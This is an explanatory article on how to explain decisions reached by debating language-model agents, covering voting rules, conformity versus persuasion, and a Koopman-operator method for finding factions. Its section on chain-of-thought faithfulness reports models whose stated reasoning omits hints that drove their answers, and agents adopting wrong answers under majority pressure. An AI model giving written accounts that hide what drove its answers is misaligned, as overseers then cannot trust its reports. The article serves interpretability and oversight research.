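# Explaining group decisions by language-model agents: attributing debates and votes to factions and lines of reasoning

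## What has to be explained when a group of agents decides

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's messages and revise their answers over multiple rounds. Each agent is a language model (a program that produces text) with its own instructions and its own view of the exchange. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. At the end, a rule turns their answers into one decision. Developers have tried the method on mathematics, coding and medical questions, hoping that agents will catch one another's mistakes.

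Anyone who relies on a group's decision may have to explain why the group reached it. An attribution is a statement of how much an agent, a faction or a line of reasoning contributed to the decision. A faction is a subset of agents whose positions change together and separately from those of the other agents. A line of reasoning is a sequence of steps, shared by one or more agents, that leads to an answer. A debate produces a lot of fluent argument to draw on, so writing an attribution is much easier than finding out whether it is true.

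### From separate answers to one decision

In round 0, each agent answers alone. Researchers usually call these answers independent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean only that the agents have not yet communicated, so five copies of one model can still make the same mistake. In every later round, each agent receives the question, its own previous response and the other agents' responses, then answers again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used this protocol with three agents, for three rounds in the main experiments and twelve in a smaller set.

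The debate then needs a way to stop. According to Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems use a majority vote, a judge (one agent with the power to decide) or consensus, and nearly all also cap the number of rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of voting: one vote per agent, a ranking of the candidate answers, approval of as many answers as the agent likes, and a budget of 25 points to divide among the answers. It also tests three consensus rules, under which discussion continues until more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them agree.

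An explanation of a group decision has to include the decision rule, because changing the rule alone can change the results substantially. Kaesberg and colleagues varied only the rule. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, the voting rules averaged 54.8% on a set of long murder mysteries, and the consensus rules averaged 28.4%. On a set of difficult exam questions, the consensus rules did better, with 36.0% against 31.1%. The voting averages exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

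### What the record holds and what it leaves out

The trace of a debate is the full record of every message, answer and vote, by agent and round. It can contain more than the agents saw. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied committees in which each member wrote a reply, a label for how far it agreed with the previous message, a choice among fixed options and a statement of its position. The other members received only the reply.

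These items need not change together. When Qian instructed members to be friendly, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies carried the label "strongly agree", compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. Yet in every configuration, members kept their initial option in over 90% of comparisons. An analyst who counted expressions of agreement would therefore have reported many changes of position when there were few. The 50 questions asked for opinions and had no correct answers, so members may be more willing to change position on matters of fact.

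The trace does not record the computation inside each model, so it gives no sign of a position that an agent holds but does not state. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such positions using two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The intermediate fact, Spain, never appears in the conversation. After an agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all asserted a wrong answer. For agents that switched to that answer, Ni and Zou decoded the model's internal activity at the point where the new answer began, and checked whether the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 decoded words more often than an unrelated name did.

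It did in three of four open models, by margins of 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it. They claim only that the models still represent the premise, not that the models believe it. Even this limited claim is a reason not to read a unanimous vote as five settled opinions.

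### Five agents and a reversed decision

A small invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Five agents, A to E, judge whether to approve a claim, and a majority decides.

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 and final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | approve | approve |
| B | approve | approve | reject |
| C | approve | reject | reject |
| D | reject | reject | reject |
| E | reject | reject | reject |
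| Approve–reject | 3–2 | 2–3 | 1–4 |

The group began with a majority for approval but rejected the claim by four votes to one. At least four explanations fit the table. D and E may have persuaded the others with their arguments. C's switch may have decided the outcome, since it reversed the majority. B may have followed the new majority regardless of anyone's argument. That would not be surprising, since *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of debates about logic problems, reports that majority pressure suppresses agents' independent corrections. Or the switches may have been random. In Hao and colleagues' experiments with five agents, 37% of answers to disputed questions changed when an agent reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses.

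More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, C might have switched at random, and B might have switched because C did. D and E rejected the claim before C and B switched to rejecting it, but that order is compatible with all four explanations.

### Agents, reasons and alternatives

"Why did the group reject the claim?" can be a question about which agents or factions mattered, which reasons mattered, or what would have changed the outcome. These are different questions, though people often treat them as one. For example, suppose that D objects because the claim's source does not support it, E objects because the claim's arithmetic is wrong, and D's objection, not E's, persuades C.

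Even with the same trace, which agents account for the decision depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, C, D and E cast the three votes needed to reject, and B's later switch only widened the margin. If rejection had required more than 66% of the vote, three votes out of five would have fallen short, and B's switch would have completed the decision. Under unanimity there would have been no decision, because A held out.

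The answer looks different for reasons than for votes. E's vote counted as much as D's, but E's point about the arithmetic persuaded nobody. Members of a faction can also vote together for contradictory reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three medical agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give mutually exclusive accounts of how the drug works. In the paper's three-agent debates, explicit contradictions between agreeing agents became rarer after discussion, while the texts of their reasoning became slightly less similar. The drop in contradictions is the weaker finding because it does not hold under worst-case assumptions about questions on which no majority formed. The loss of similarity was small on multiple-choice questions and clearer on more open ones.

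What would have changed the outcome is a separate question. Without D's objection, C might still have switched after reading E's. In that case, C switched because of D's reason, although the decision did not depend on it. If C had kept its first answer, the outcome would have depended on why B switched. If B switched because of D's argument, B would still have switched, and the group would still have rejected the claim, three to two. If B was following the majority, there would have been no rejecting majority to follow, and the group would have approved the claim, three to two. The trace cannot show which outcome would have occurred, because C did not keep its first answer.

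### Why the agents' own accounts do not settle it

In its round 1 message, C will almost certainly give a reason for the change, and it may well be a good one. A good reason makes the explanation plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, but the explanation is faithful only if it describes what produced the decision.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions for a single model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step explains nothing if replacing it with its negation would leave the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the reasoning, not on some other factor that the model rationalizes afterwards. The account must be complete, naming every critical cause, though it may leave out much of the detailed computation. Finally, it should be sound,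 following the standards of correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the necessary conditions but concede that it is not strict, since a model can reason badly, and a true description of bad reasoning is still faithful in the sense that matters for an audit.

Much of the evidence comes from planted hints. A researcher adds a suggested answer to the question, selects the cases where it changed the model's answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues review, the chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 53.9% for hints that relied on the models' tendency to agree with a suggested view.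 A peer's stated answer in a debate is a similar cue.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same cases and got rates almost 13 points apart, with the methods differing most on hints that invite agreement. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests of this sort can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, even the best model in Young's set left the hint out about one time in ten. The problem also appears without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues on logical inconsistencies, such as a model answering yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and adds cases in which the chain of thought omits important parts of the decision.

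Which text the trace keeps also matters. Many models write a long private chain of thought and then a shorter visible answer. Using a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the private texts and 28.6% of the visible ones acknowledged a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and reports that they diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. A trace that stores only the messages between agents omits the private text, which is more likely to mention the hint.

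Batra and colleagues tested whether agents in a debate choose an answer before they write their reasons. They forced each agent to answer just after it had read its peers' messages and before it could write any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answers, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4%, 52.4% and 48.5% of cases for the three models tested. When agents reconsidered without seeing peers' messages, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. So in about half or more of the changes made during debate, the agent's new answer could be obtained before it wrote its argument. Reading a peer's argument can still matter. On one of the models, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed shifted the reader's preference about twice as much as the answer alone did. Peers' reasoning may therefore have changed C's answer, even if C's own written reasons don't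 show how. All three models were small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Khan and Dey (2026) argue in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* that even if all five agents gave faithful accounts of themselves, those accounts would describe individual agents and not the collective process. C can report what influenced its own position, but whether the group had divided into two camps, and how long the division would last, are facts about all five agents together. Khan and Dey propose to infer these facts from how positions change between rounds. They have tried this on simulated agents, but not on language models exchanging text.

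### The mathematics of changing positions

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, built so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An agent's belief embedding is the embedding of its current message. With these embeddings, the five messages in a round become five points, and an analyst can measure how far apart they are and how they move.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with connections between them, called edges. In Tillmann's description of debates, the vertices are agents, and an edge means that one agent can see another's output. With five agents, the graph has 20 one-way edges if each agent reads all the others, and five if each reads only one other.

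Eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe what happens when agents apply the same updating rule every round. In Khan and Dey's smallest example, two agents with numerical opinions move part of the way towards their average in each round. If they move a fifth of the way, opinions of 0 and 10 become 1 and 9, then 1.8 and 8.2. One opinion stays below the average and the other equally far above it, but each round multiplies both distances by 0.8. This pattern is an eigenvector of the rule, and 0.8 is its eigenvalue.

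Five agents have several such patterns, each with its own factor. After ten rounds, a factor of 0.5 leaves about a thousandth of the original disagreement, while a factor of 0.9 leaves about a third. The pattern that fades most slowly is called the slow mode. Each agent's sign in it, plus or minus, shows which side of the group's most persistent disagreement that agent is on.

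## Separating the effect of the vote from the effect of the debate

The first step in explaining a group decision is to apply the decision rule to the round-0 answers and compare the result with the final decision. If the two match, the group would have made the same decision without any debate, so there is no change of outcome to explain. In the five-agent example, the agents would have approved the claim three to two at round 0 but rejected it four to one in the final vote, so something after round 0 changed the outcome.

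Reversals seem to be the less common outcome. Batra and colleagues looked at three-agent debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity. Across their three models, the final answer matched the initial majority's in 73% to 83% of these debates.

Errors in extracting the agents' answers can distort the comparison between the vote and the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, scored the same kind of debate about school mathematics with two extraction methods. With a method from earlier work, two rounds of debate beat the round-0 vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, unreadable answers were most frequent in round 0, which makes the early vote look worse than it was. An analyst who finds a reversal should therefore first check that all the round-0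 answers are readable.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, commonsense questions and judgments of which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. They compared a single agent, a vote on the round-0 answers, and nine variants of debate that differed in which agents read which others and in the number of rounds.

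| Model | One agent | Best debate variant | Round-0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On these averages, voting alone accounts for the whole gain over a single agent, and debate then loses some of it. However, the Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic questions on which the vote scored 99% and the debate variant with the best overall average scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote and that variant are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%, while Llama's vote still leads by about two points. Every debate variant beat Qwen's vote on professional medicine, but only by three to six questions out of 272.

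Batra and colleagues' later experiments had similar results. Three rounds of debate improved on the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by 0.5 points for the third, which was statistically inconclusive.

### Why the average belief stays where it is

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it, itself included. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is a Bayesian update.)

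Suppose agents A to E each start with a weight of 3 on approval and 2 on rejection. Each then approves with probability 0.6, and the number of approvals in round 0 determines the belief that all five hold at the start of round 1.

| Approvals in round 0 | Probability | Belief in approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
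| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The probability-weighted average of the beliefs in the last column is 0.6, the same as the starting value. This is because the group produces 5 × 0.6 = 3 approvals on average, which brings the weight on approval to 6 out of 10. The same holds for any starting weights. If an answer has a share p of a total weight S, and n agents each give it with probability p, the expected new share is (pS + pn) / (S + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale when its expected next value is always its current value.

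The derivation assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Choi and colleagues show that this is true when identical agents all read one another, and when agents work in isolation. It can fail when agents form a ring and read only their neighbours. In their example with four agents, only one gives the correct answer in round 0. The agent opposite doesn't see that answer, so its belief in it drops from 0.5 to 0.2, while the other three agents' beliefs drop only to 0.4. Its belief can then be expected to rise towards theirs in the next round.

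### A neutral average and a reversed decision

The martingale result describes an average over many possible debates, so a particular debate can still change the decision. In the table, belief in approval rises in 34% of cases and falls in 32%. In the running example, round 0 produced three approvals, so belief stays at 0.6, but each agent still has a 40% chance of rejecting when it next answers. Although the model includes no persuasion, if the five agents follow it for two more rounds, the final vote rejects the claim in about 32% of debates that begin with this three-to-two majority for approval.

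Hao and colleagues' experiments show the same cancellation in real decisions. They compared majority votes on 4,900 questions after five agents had reconsidered alone with votes after the agents had read one another's reasoning. The second procedure turned 107 wrong decisions into right ones and 107 right decisions into wrong ones, so these 214 changes had no net effect on accuracy. Some of them may not be due to the peers' reasoning, since running the same procedure again would also have changed some votes.

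The vote can change even when the average belief does not. In the numerical case, the probability that the vote approves falls from 68.3% at round 0 to 66.7% after one exchange, while the average belief stays at 0.6. A majority vote is more reliable than one agent because independent errors partly cancel. The exchange makes the errors less independent, since all five agents then build on the same chance results from round 0. Batra and colleagues measured this loss as a number of effective independent voters, which for three agents is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. On questions that initially divided the agents, 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters remained after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone for twelve rounds.

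It is less certain how well the model describes language-model agents. It gives an answer the same weight whether the argument behind it is good or bad, so it assumes that arguments have no effect. Choi and colleagues tested the model's prediction by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen on professional medicine, where accuracy stayed between 80.2% and 80.3%, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The published series also starts at round 1, so it leaves out the effect of the first exchange, which may be where the biggest change occurs. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% when answering alone and 54.0% in round 1.

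Other work tries to make the average move upwards. Choi and colleagues froze any agent that reached the correct answer, which raised the five-round result on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. In practice, this requires knowing the answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting agents by confidence produces an upward drift if confidence correlates with correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from training agents to criticise what they read, provided that the criticism favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

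These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read. The martingale is most useful to an analyst as a null hypothesis. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses it this way, then reports debates that depart from it. To claim that arguments moved the group, an analyst has to show more than the reversals that would occur anyway.

### Asking again without the other agents

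The difference between the round-0 vote and the final vote still combines the effect of reading what peers wrote with the effect of having another attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects using teams of ten identical agents. In one condition the agents debated as usual, in another they revised their answers alone, and in a third they read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems.

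On difficult arithmetic problems, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 25.6% at its first attempt, and debate raised the team's score to 58.8%. However, scores were as high without debate, reaching 61.0% when agents revised alone and 63.2% when they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% under debate and 48.3% when revising alone, while for Llama-3.1-8B the two conditions did not differ significantly. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic steps, so that control is not a pure placebo.

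In Hao and colleagues' experiments, the majority vote was correct on 76.22% of questions in round 0. This rose to 77.35% both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read their peers' full reasoning. An analyst who compared only the first and last votes would have credited the debate with a gain that the agents also made without it.

### Instability, conformity and persuasion

The same study offers a way to classify individual switches. Hao and colleagues took 1,040 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed in round 0. For each of the 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question, they called the model three times, always starting from the same round-0 answer. The first prompt contained only the agent's own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. The second also included its peers' answers, and the third also included both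 their answers and their reasoning.

Agents changed their answers in 36.98% of pairs when reconsidering alone, 46.85% when they saw answers, and 50.56% when they saw reasoning as well. The pairs can then be grouped by comparing an agent's three responses.

| What the agent did | Kind of switch | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | instability | 1,923 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | conformity | 960 |
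| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | persuasion | 487 |
| Never changed | none | 1,687 |
| Any other pattern | unclassified | 143 |

Hao and colleagues call the middle groups strict conformity and reasoning-only peer adoption. They calculate a strict-conformity rate of 29.30% by dividing the 960 strict-conformity pairs by the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. The raw switching rate of 46.85% would greatly overstate the influence of peers' answers, because 55.1% of the 2,436 switches came from agents that also changed their answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same answer.

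None of the labels implies that a switch was a mistake. Agents that conformed corrected 349 wrong answers, abandoned 295 right ones, and switched from one wrong answer to another 316 times. Agents that were persuaded did no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. The order of the tests also affects the counts, because an agent that would have yielded to either the answers or the arguments counts as a conformist. The persuasion count of 487 may therefore understate how often arguments were sufficient.

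Even when an agent switches its answer only after reading a peer's reasoning, it may be responding to the appearance of an argument rather than its content. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues showed agents a single peer with a wrong answer, using cases they had selected as prone to harmful switches. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw the answer alone. Adding text that looked like reasoning but contained nothing about the question raised this to 78.2%, and adding a plausible wrong argument raised it to 87.0%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the text with no relevant content reduced adoption from 20.0% to 11.8%, while the plausible argument increased it to 37.2%. The texts also differed in length, so their content is not the only possible cause of these differences.

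### Noise in the labels

Each label is based on one call per condition, but identical calls can produce different answers. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions three times each, with no peers and no change in the prompt, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed. Part of the apparent instability is a reaction to the request, since agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

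This noise can look like conformity. An agent that ignores its peers but changes its answer 30% of the time when asked again will keep its answer in the first call and change it in the second with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If the question has two options and each has been chosen by someone in the group, every such switch matches a peer's answer and is counted as conformity.

There is good evidence that some of the measured conformity is real. Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, then varied only how many of four peers appeared to give the correct answer. With no correct peer, 5.6% of agents answered correctly. This rose to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Because only the displayed answers differed between conditions, they must have caused most of the increase.

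The rates differ widely between models. On the questions that divided each model's own agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' answers, it changed fewer of its own, 47.83%. An analyst therefore has to measure how often the model used in the debate changes its answers alone, preferably with the same instructions.

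### What this says about B and C

C switched in round 1, after reading two peers that approved the claim (A and B) and two that rejected it (D and E). B switched in round 2, when only A still agreed with it and three peers had rejected the claim. Conformity is a likelier explanation for B's switch than for C's, because C had no majority among its peers to follow. Hao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o also suggest this. Among agents that were stable when alone and had two peers on their side, seeing the peers' answers led 22.4% of initially correct agents to adopt a wrong answer, and 34.0% of initially wrong agents to adopt the correct answer when a peer had given it. With only one peer on their side, the figures were 41.6% and 47.9%. The comparison is loose, because their questions had more than two options and their agents saw peers' answers in only one round.

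To classify the switches properly, the analyst has to run the three conditions on each agent. C starts from its round-0 approval in each condition. It reconsiders alone in the first, sees the four answers in the second, and reads the four messages in the third. B starts from its round-1 approval and receives its peers' round-1 answers and messages. Because single calls are noisy, each condition needs many repetitions. These reruns can also test an existing attribution.

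Suppose that in 20 repetitions C rejects the claim 4 times when alone, 6 times after seeing the answers and 16 times after reading the messages. These invented figures would be evidence of persuasion, but they would not prove that persuasion caused the switch in the trace. If they are the true frequencies, at most 6 of the 16 switches would also have happened if C had seen only the answers. At least 10 therefore needed the reasoning, but the figures don't show whether the switch in the trace was one of them.

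The trace alone supports much less than this. It records C once, under one condition, and doesn't show what C would have done alone or with only the answers. B's case is even harder to interpret, because between B's two responses the majority changed, C produced a new argument for rejection, and D and E restated theirs. Even the round-0 majority is a single draw. If all five agents rejected the claim with probability 0.6, they would still approve it by majority 32% of the time, and the later "reversal" might just be a second, more typical draw.

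If C switched at random and B followed, instability created the new majority and conformity enlarged it. The group would then have rejected the claim even if nobody had argued against it, however good D's and E's arguments were.

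## Finding factions from how positions change: the Koopman method

Testing B and C separately may explain each agent's switch, but it doesn't show whether the agents moved as blocs. Khan and Dey's method, published in August 2026, starts from the group. An analyst fits a single rule to how all the agents' positions change from one round to the next, finds the rule's slow mode, and looks at which agents are on each side of it. The fit also estimates how many rounds the disagreement will last. Khan and Dey also claim that the fit shows when its division into factions is valid.

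### A linear rule for irregular changes

Agents rarely change position by the same proportion every round. However, a quantity that changes by a different proportion each round can change by a constant one when measured differently. For example, if each round replaces a number with its square root, 10,000 becomes 100, then 10, then about 3.2. The number shrinks by a different factor each time, but its base-10 logarithm halves every round, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5.

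An observable is any number calculated from the state of a system, such as the distance between two agents' positions. In the 1930s, Bernard Koopman proposed studying systems through their observables, as Mezić, Cortés and colleagues explain in *Koopman operator theory* (2026). The Koopman operator K converts an observable ψ into a new observable Kψ, which gives the value of ψ one step later. If z is the state of the debate and F(z) is its state after one more round, then (Kψ)(z) = ψ(F(z)). If agents answer partly at random, Kψ gives the expected value of ψ after that round.

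The operator is linear even when F is not, because the later value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their later values. This description is exact, but there are infinitely many observables, so in practice an analyst has to work with a finite selection.

Some observables change by the same factor every round. These are the operator's eigenfunctions, and the factors are their eigenvalues. One example is the difference between the opinions of two agents that each move a fraction α of the way towards their average. If their opinions are x₁ and x₂ and their mean is m, the new opinions are (1 − α)x₁ + αm and (1 − α)x₂ + αm. Subtracting one from the other cancels αm, so the new difference is (1 − α) times the old one. With α = 0.2, the eigenvalue is 0.8, and the difference halves every ln 2 / (−ln 0.8) ≈ 3.1 rounds. The mean doesn't change, so its eigenvalue is 1.

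Mezić and colleagues also prove that the product of two eigenfunctions is an eigenfunction. The squared difference between the two agents' positions is therefore also an eigenfunction, with an eigenvalue of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a single disagreement can produce several eigenvalues.

### From messages to two sides

Khan and Dey's procedure starts by embedding the messages. With N agents and d numbers per embedding, the state of one round is a list of N × d numbers. The analyst then subtracts the group's mean embedding from each agent's embedding, which removes any movement the whole group shares. In the five-agent example, scoring "approve" as 1 and "reject" as −1 gives a round-0 mean of 0.2. After subtraction, A, B and C are at 0.8, and D and E are at −1.2.

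The next step is to choose the observables, which together form a dictionary. Khan and Dey use the constant 1, all N × d centred numbers, and typically 40 to 60 cosines of random weighted sums of those numbers. The cosines are meant to capture nonlinear changes, but they made little difference in the simulations. Across 12 configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed convergence times was 0.85 with the cosines and 0.87 without them.

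The analyst then pairs each round with the next and finds the matrix that best converts the dictionary's values in one round into its values in the next. Khan and Dey do this by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large coefficients. If each row of Ψ holds the values for one round and the same row of Ψ⁺ holds the values for the next, the solution is (ΨᵀΨ + ρI)⁻¹ΨᵀΨ⁺, where I is the identity matrix and the penalty ρ is 10⁻⁶. This way of estimating the operator is called extended dynamic mode decomposition.

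The analyst sorts the fitted matrix's eigenvalues by size. Khan and Dey discard any of size 0.985 or more because they take these to represent quantities the debate conserves. The largest remaining size is |λ2|, and the corresponding eigenvector is the slow mode. It contains d numbers for each agent, called the agent's loading. To reduce each loading to a single score, the analyst projects the loadings onto the direction in which they vary most. The sign of an agent's score shows which side the agent is on.

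The procedure reports these two sides only if |λ2| is above 0.9. Otherwise it reports that there is no metastable structure, meaning no split that lasts many rounds, and names no factions.

### Simulated agents without arguments

In Khan and Dey's simulations, an agent's belief is a list of numbers. In each round, an agent gives every neighbour a weight proportional to exp(βs), where s is the similarity of their beliefs. Similarity is 1 for beliefs that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The agent then moves its belief a fraction α of the way towards the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. Some experiments also add random noise.

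The parameter β controls how strongly agents favour those who already agree with them. At β = 0, all neighbours count equally. At β = 4, the value in the faction experiment, a neighbour that fully agrees counts about 55 times as much as an unrelated one (e⁴ ≈ 55). Agents that agree therefore reinforce one another's positions. When Khan and Dey raised β from 2 to 3 in one group of 16 agents, 1 − |λ2| fell by a factor of five and the group took much longer to agree.

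This model leaves out a lot of what happens in a real debate. An agent's influence depends only on whether others already agree with it, so a good argument counts no more than a bad one. Without noise, no belief can move outside the range the group's beliefs already cover, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models do move outside it.

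### How long a disagreement lasts

Khan and Dey measure disagreement as the agents' total distance from the group mean, divided by its starting value. If the slow mode dominates, disagreement after t rounds is at most C|λ2|ᵗ, where C is a constant. The number of rounds needed to bring it below a tolerance ε is then

T = ln(C/ε) / (−ln |λ2|), rounded up.

With C = 1, |λ2| = 0.881 and a tolerance of 0.05, this gives 2.996 / 0.1267 = 23.6, so the deadline is 24 rounds. The deadline is sensitive to the eigenvalue.

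| Factor per round | Left after 2 rounds | Left after 5 rounds | Rounds to fall below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 33% | 14 |
| 0.881 | 78% | 53% | 24 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 29 |
| 0.985 | 97% | 93% | 199 |

The 0.881 figure comes from a simulated question-answering task. Twelve agents chose among four options by majority, and 60% of them began with a weak preference for the correct one. Khan and Dey estimated the eigenvalue from 15 debates and tested the resulting deadline of 24 rounds on 60 others. In all 60, the majority answer did not change after the deadline. On average, disagreement fell below 5% by round 12.7, so the deadline was about twice as long as needed.

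They also tested 24 configurations that varied the number of agents, the network density, α and β. The deadline was later than the average convergence time in 23 of them. Because the comparison uses an average over 20 runs, it doesn't show how many individual runs missed the deadline. In a second comparison on the same grid, the Koopman deadline allowed enough time in all 24 configurations, and a formula based only on the communication graph did so in half. A curve fitted to the decline in disagreement allowed enough time in 42%, although it came closer to the observed times, with a median relative error of 0.31 against 0.92. A fixed limit of five rounds allowed enough time in 4%.

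The formula's weak point is C. Disagreement can grow before it shrinks, so C = 1 is not the worst case, although Khan and Dey call it that. Suppose two patterns almost cancel at the start, with sizes 10 and −9, and are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.5 respectively each round. The visible disagreement rises from about 1 in round 0 to 10 × 0.9 − 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 in round 1.

In a later paper, *Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs*, Dey and Marchetti (2026) make the same criticism, writing that setting C to 1 "replaces the theorem by an assumption". They instead estimate C from 200 short test runs, so that the deadline holds with a chosen probability. For 60 simulated robots exchanging numbers, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a target probability of 90%, the deadline was 104 rounds. All 500 test runs met it, and the slowest took 90 rounds. Setting C to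 1 would have given a deadline of 117 rounds, which was also safe, but an analyst could not have known this without the test runs.

### Sixty debates with planted factions

To test whether the slow mode finds factions, Khan and Dey ran 60 debates with 24 agents each. Every agent started near one of two well-separated beliefs, which determined its faction. Two agents had a 50% chance of being connected if they were in the same faction and a 6% chance if they were not. With factions of equal size, an agent has on average about 5.5 neighbours in its own faction and 0.7 in the other. Khan and Dey used the faction labels only to score the procedure's results.

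Overall, the method placed 85% of agents in the correct faction. It placed every agent correctly in the 42 of 60 runs where |λ2| was above 0.9, so the other 18 runs must have averaged about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Khan and Dey say the two factions had already merged in these 18 runs, so there was no faction structure left to find.

Two simpler methods recovered the planted factions at least as well as the Koopman method. K-means, which sorts points into groups around shared centres, had an accuracy of 1.00 on the round-1 embeddings. The Fiedler partition, which divides the communication graph where its connections are weakest, scored 0.98. Khan and Dey expected this, since the starting beliefs and the graph already show the planted division. But they argue that the simpler methods always return two groups, even when the split has stopped mattering, while the Koopman method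 gives no answer in that case.

The reply has some merit, since an analyst who divides every debate into two groups will often describe factions that don't exist. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because an analyst using k-means could also embed the final messages and check whether the two original groups are still far apart. That check doesn't require an operator or eigenvalues, and Khan and Dey did not include it among their baselines.

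### Whether the explanation certifies itself

Khan and Dey call the result a self-certifying explanation because |λ2| comes from the same fit as the factions and indicates when to trust them. In the 60 runs, |λ2| separated correct partitions from guesses. However, the experiment shows only that the agents on each side started on that side and that their disagreement faded slowly. An explanation of the decision must also show that the factions affected it.

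A faction can decide the outcome without leaving a lasting split. Suppose that A, B and C had all switched to rejection in round 1 after reading D's argument. D and E would have determined the result, but the disagreement in the votes would have disappeared in one round. If the embeddings had converged as quickly, |λ2| would have been close to zero, and the procedure would have reported no factions. Conversely, two factions might disagree for 30 rounds about why to reject a claim while all their members vote to reject it.

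The same problem arises in the simulated model. Without noise, its agents only average existing beliefs, so their final position is a mixture of their starting ones. A faction that merges with the rest has therefore still helped determine where the group ended up. In the 18 low-scoring runs, the factions may have influenced the result even if they no longer organised the debate. Khan and Dey could have tested this by removing or changing a faction and rerunning the debate, but they did not do so in any of the 60 runs.

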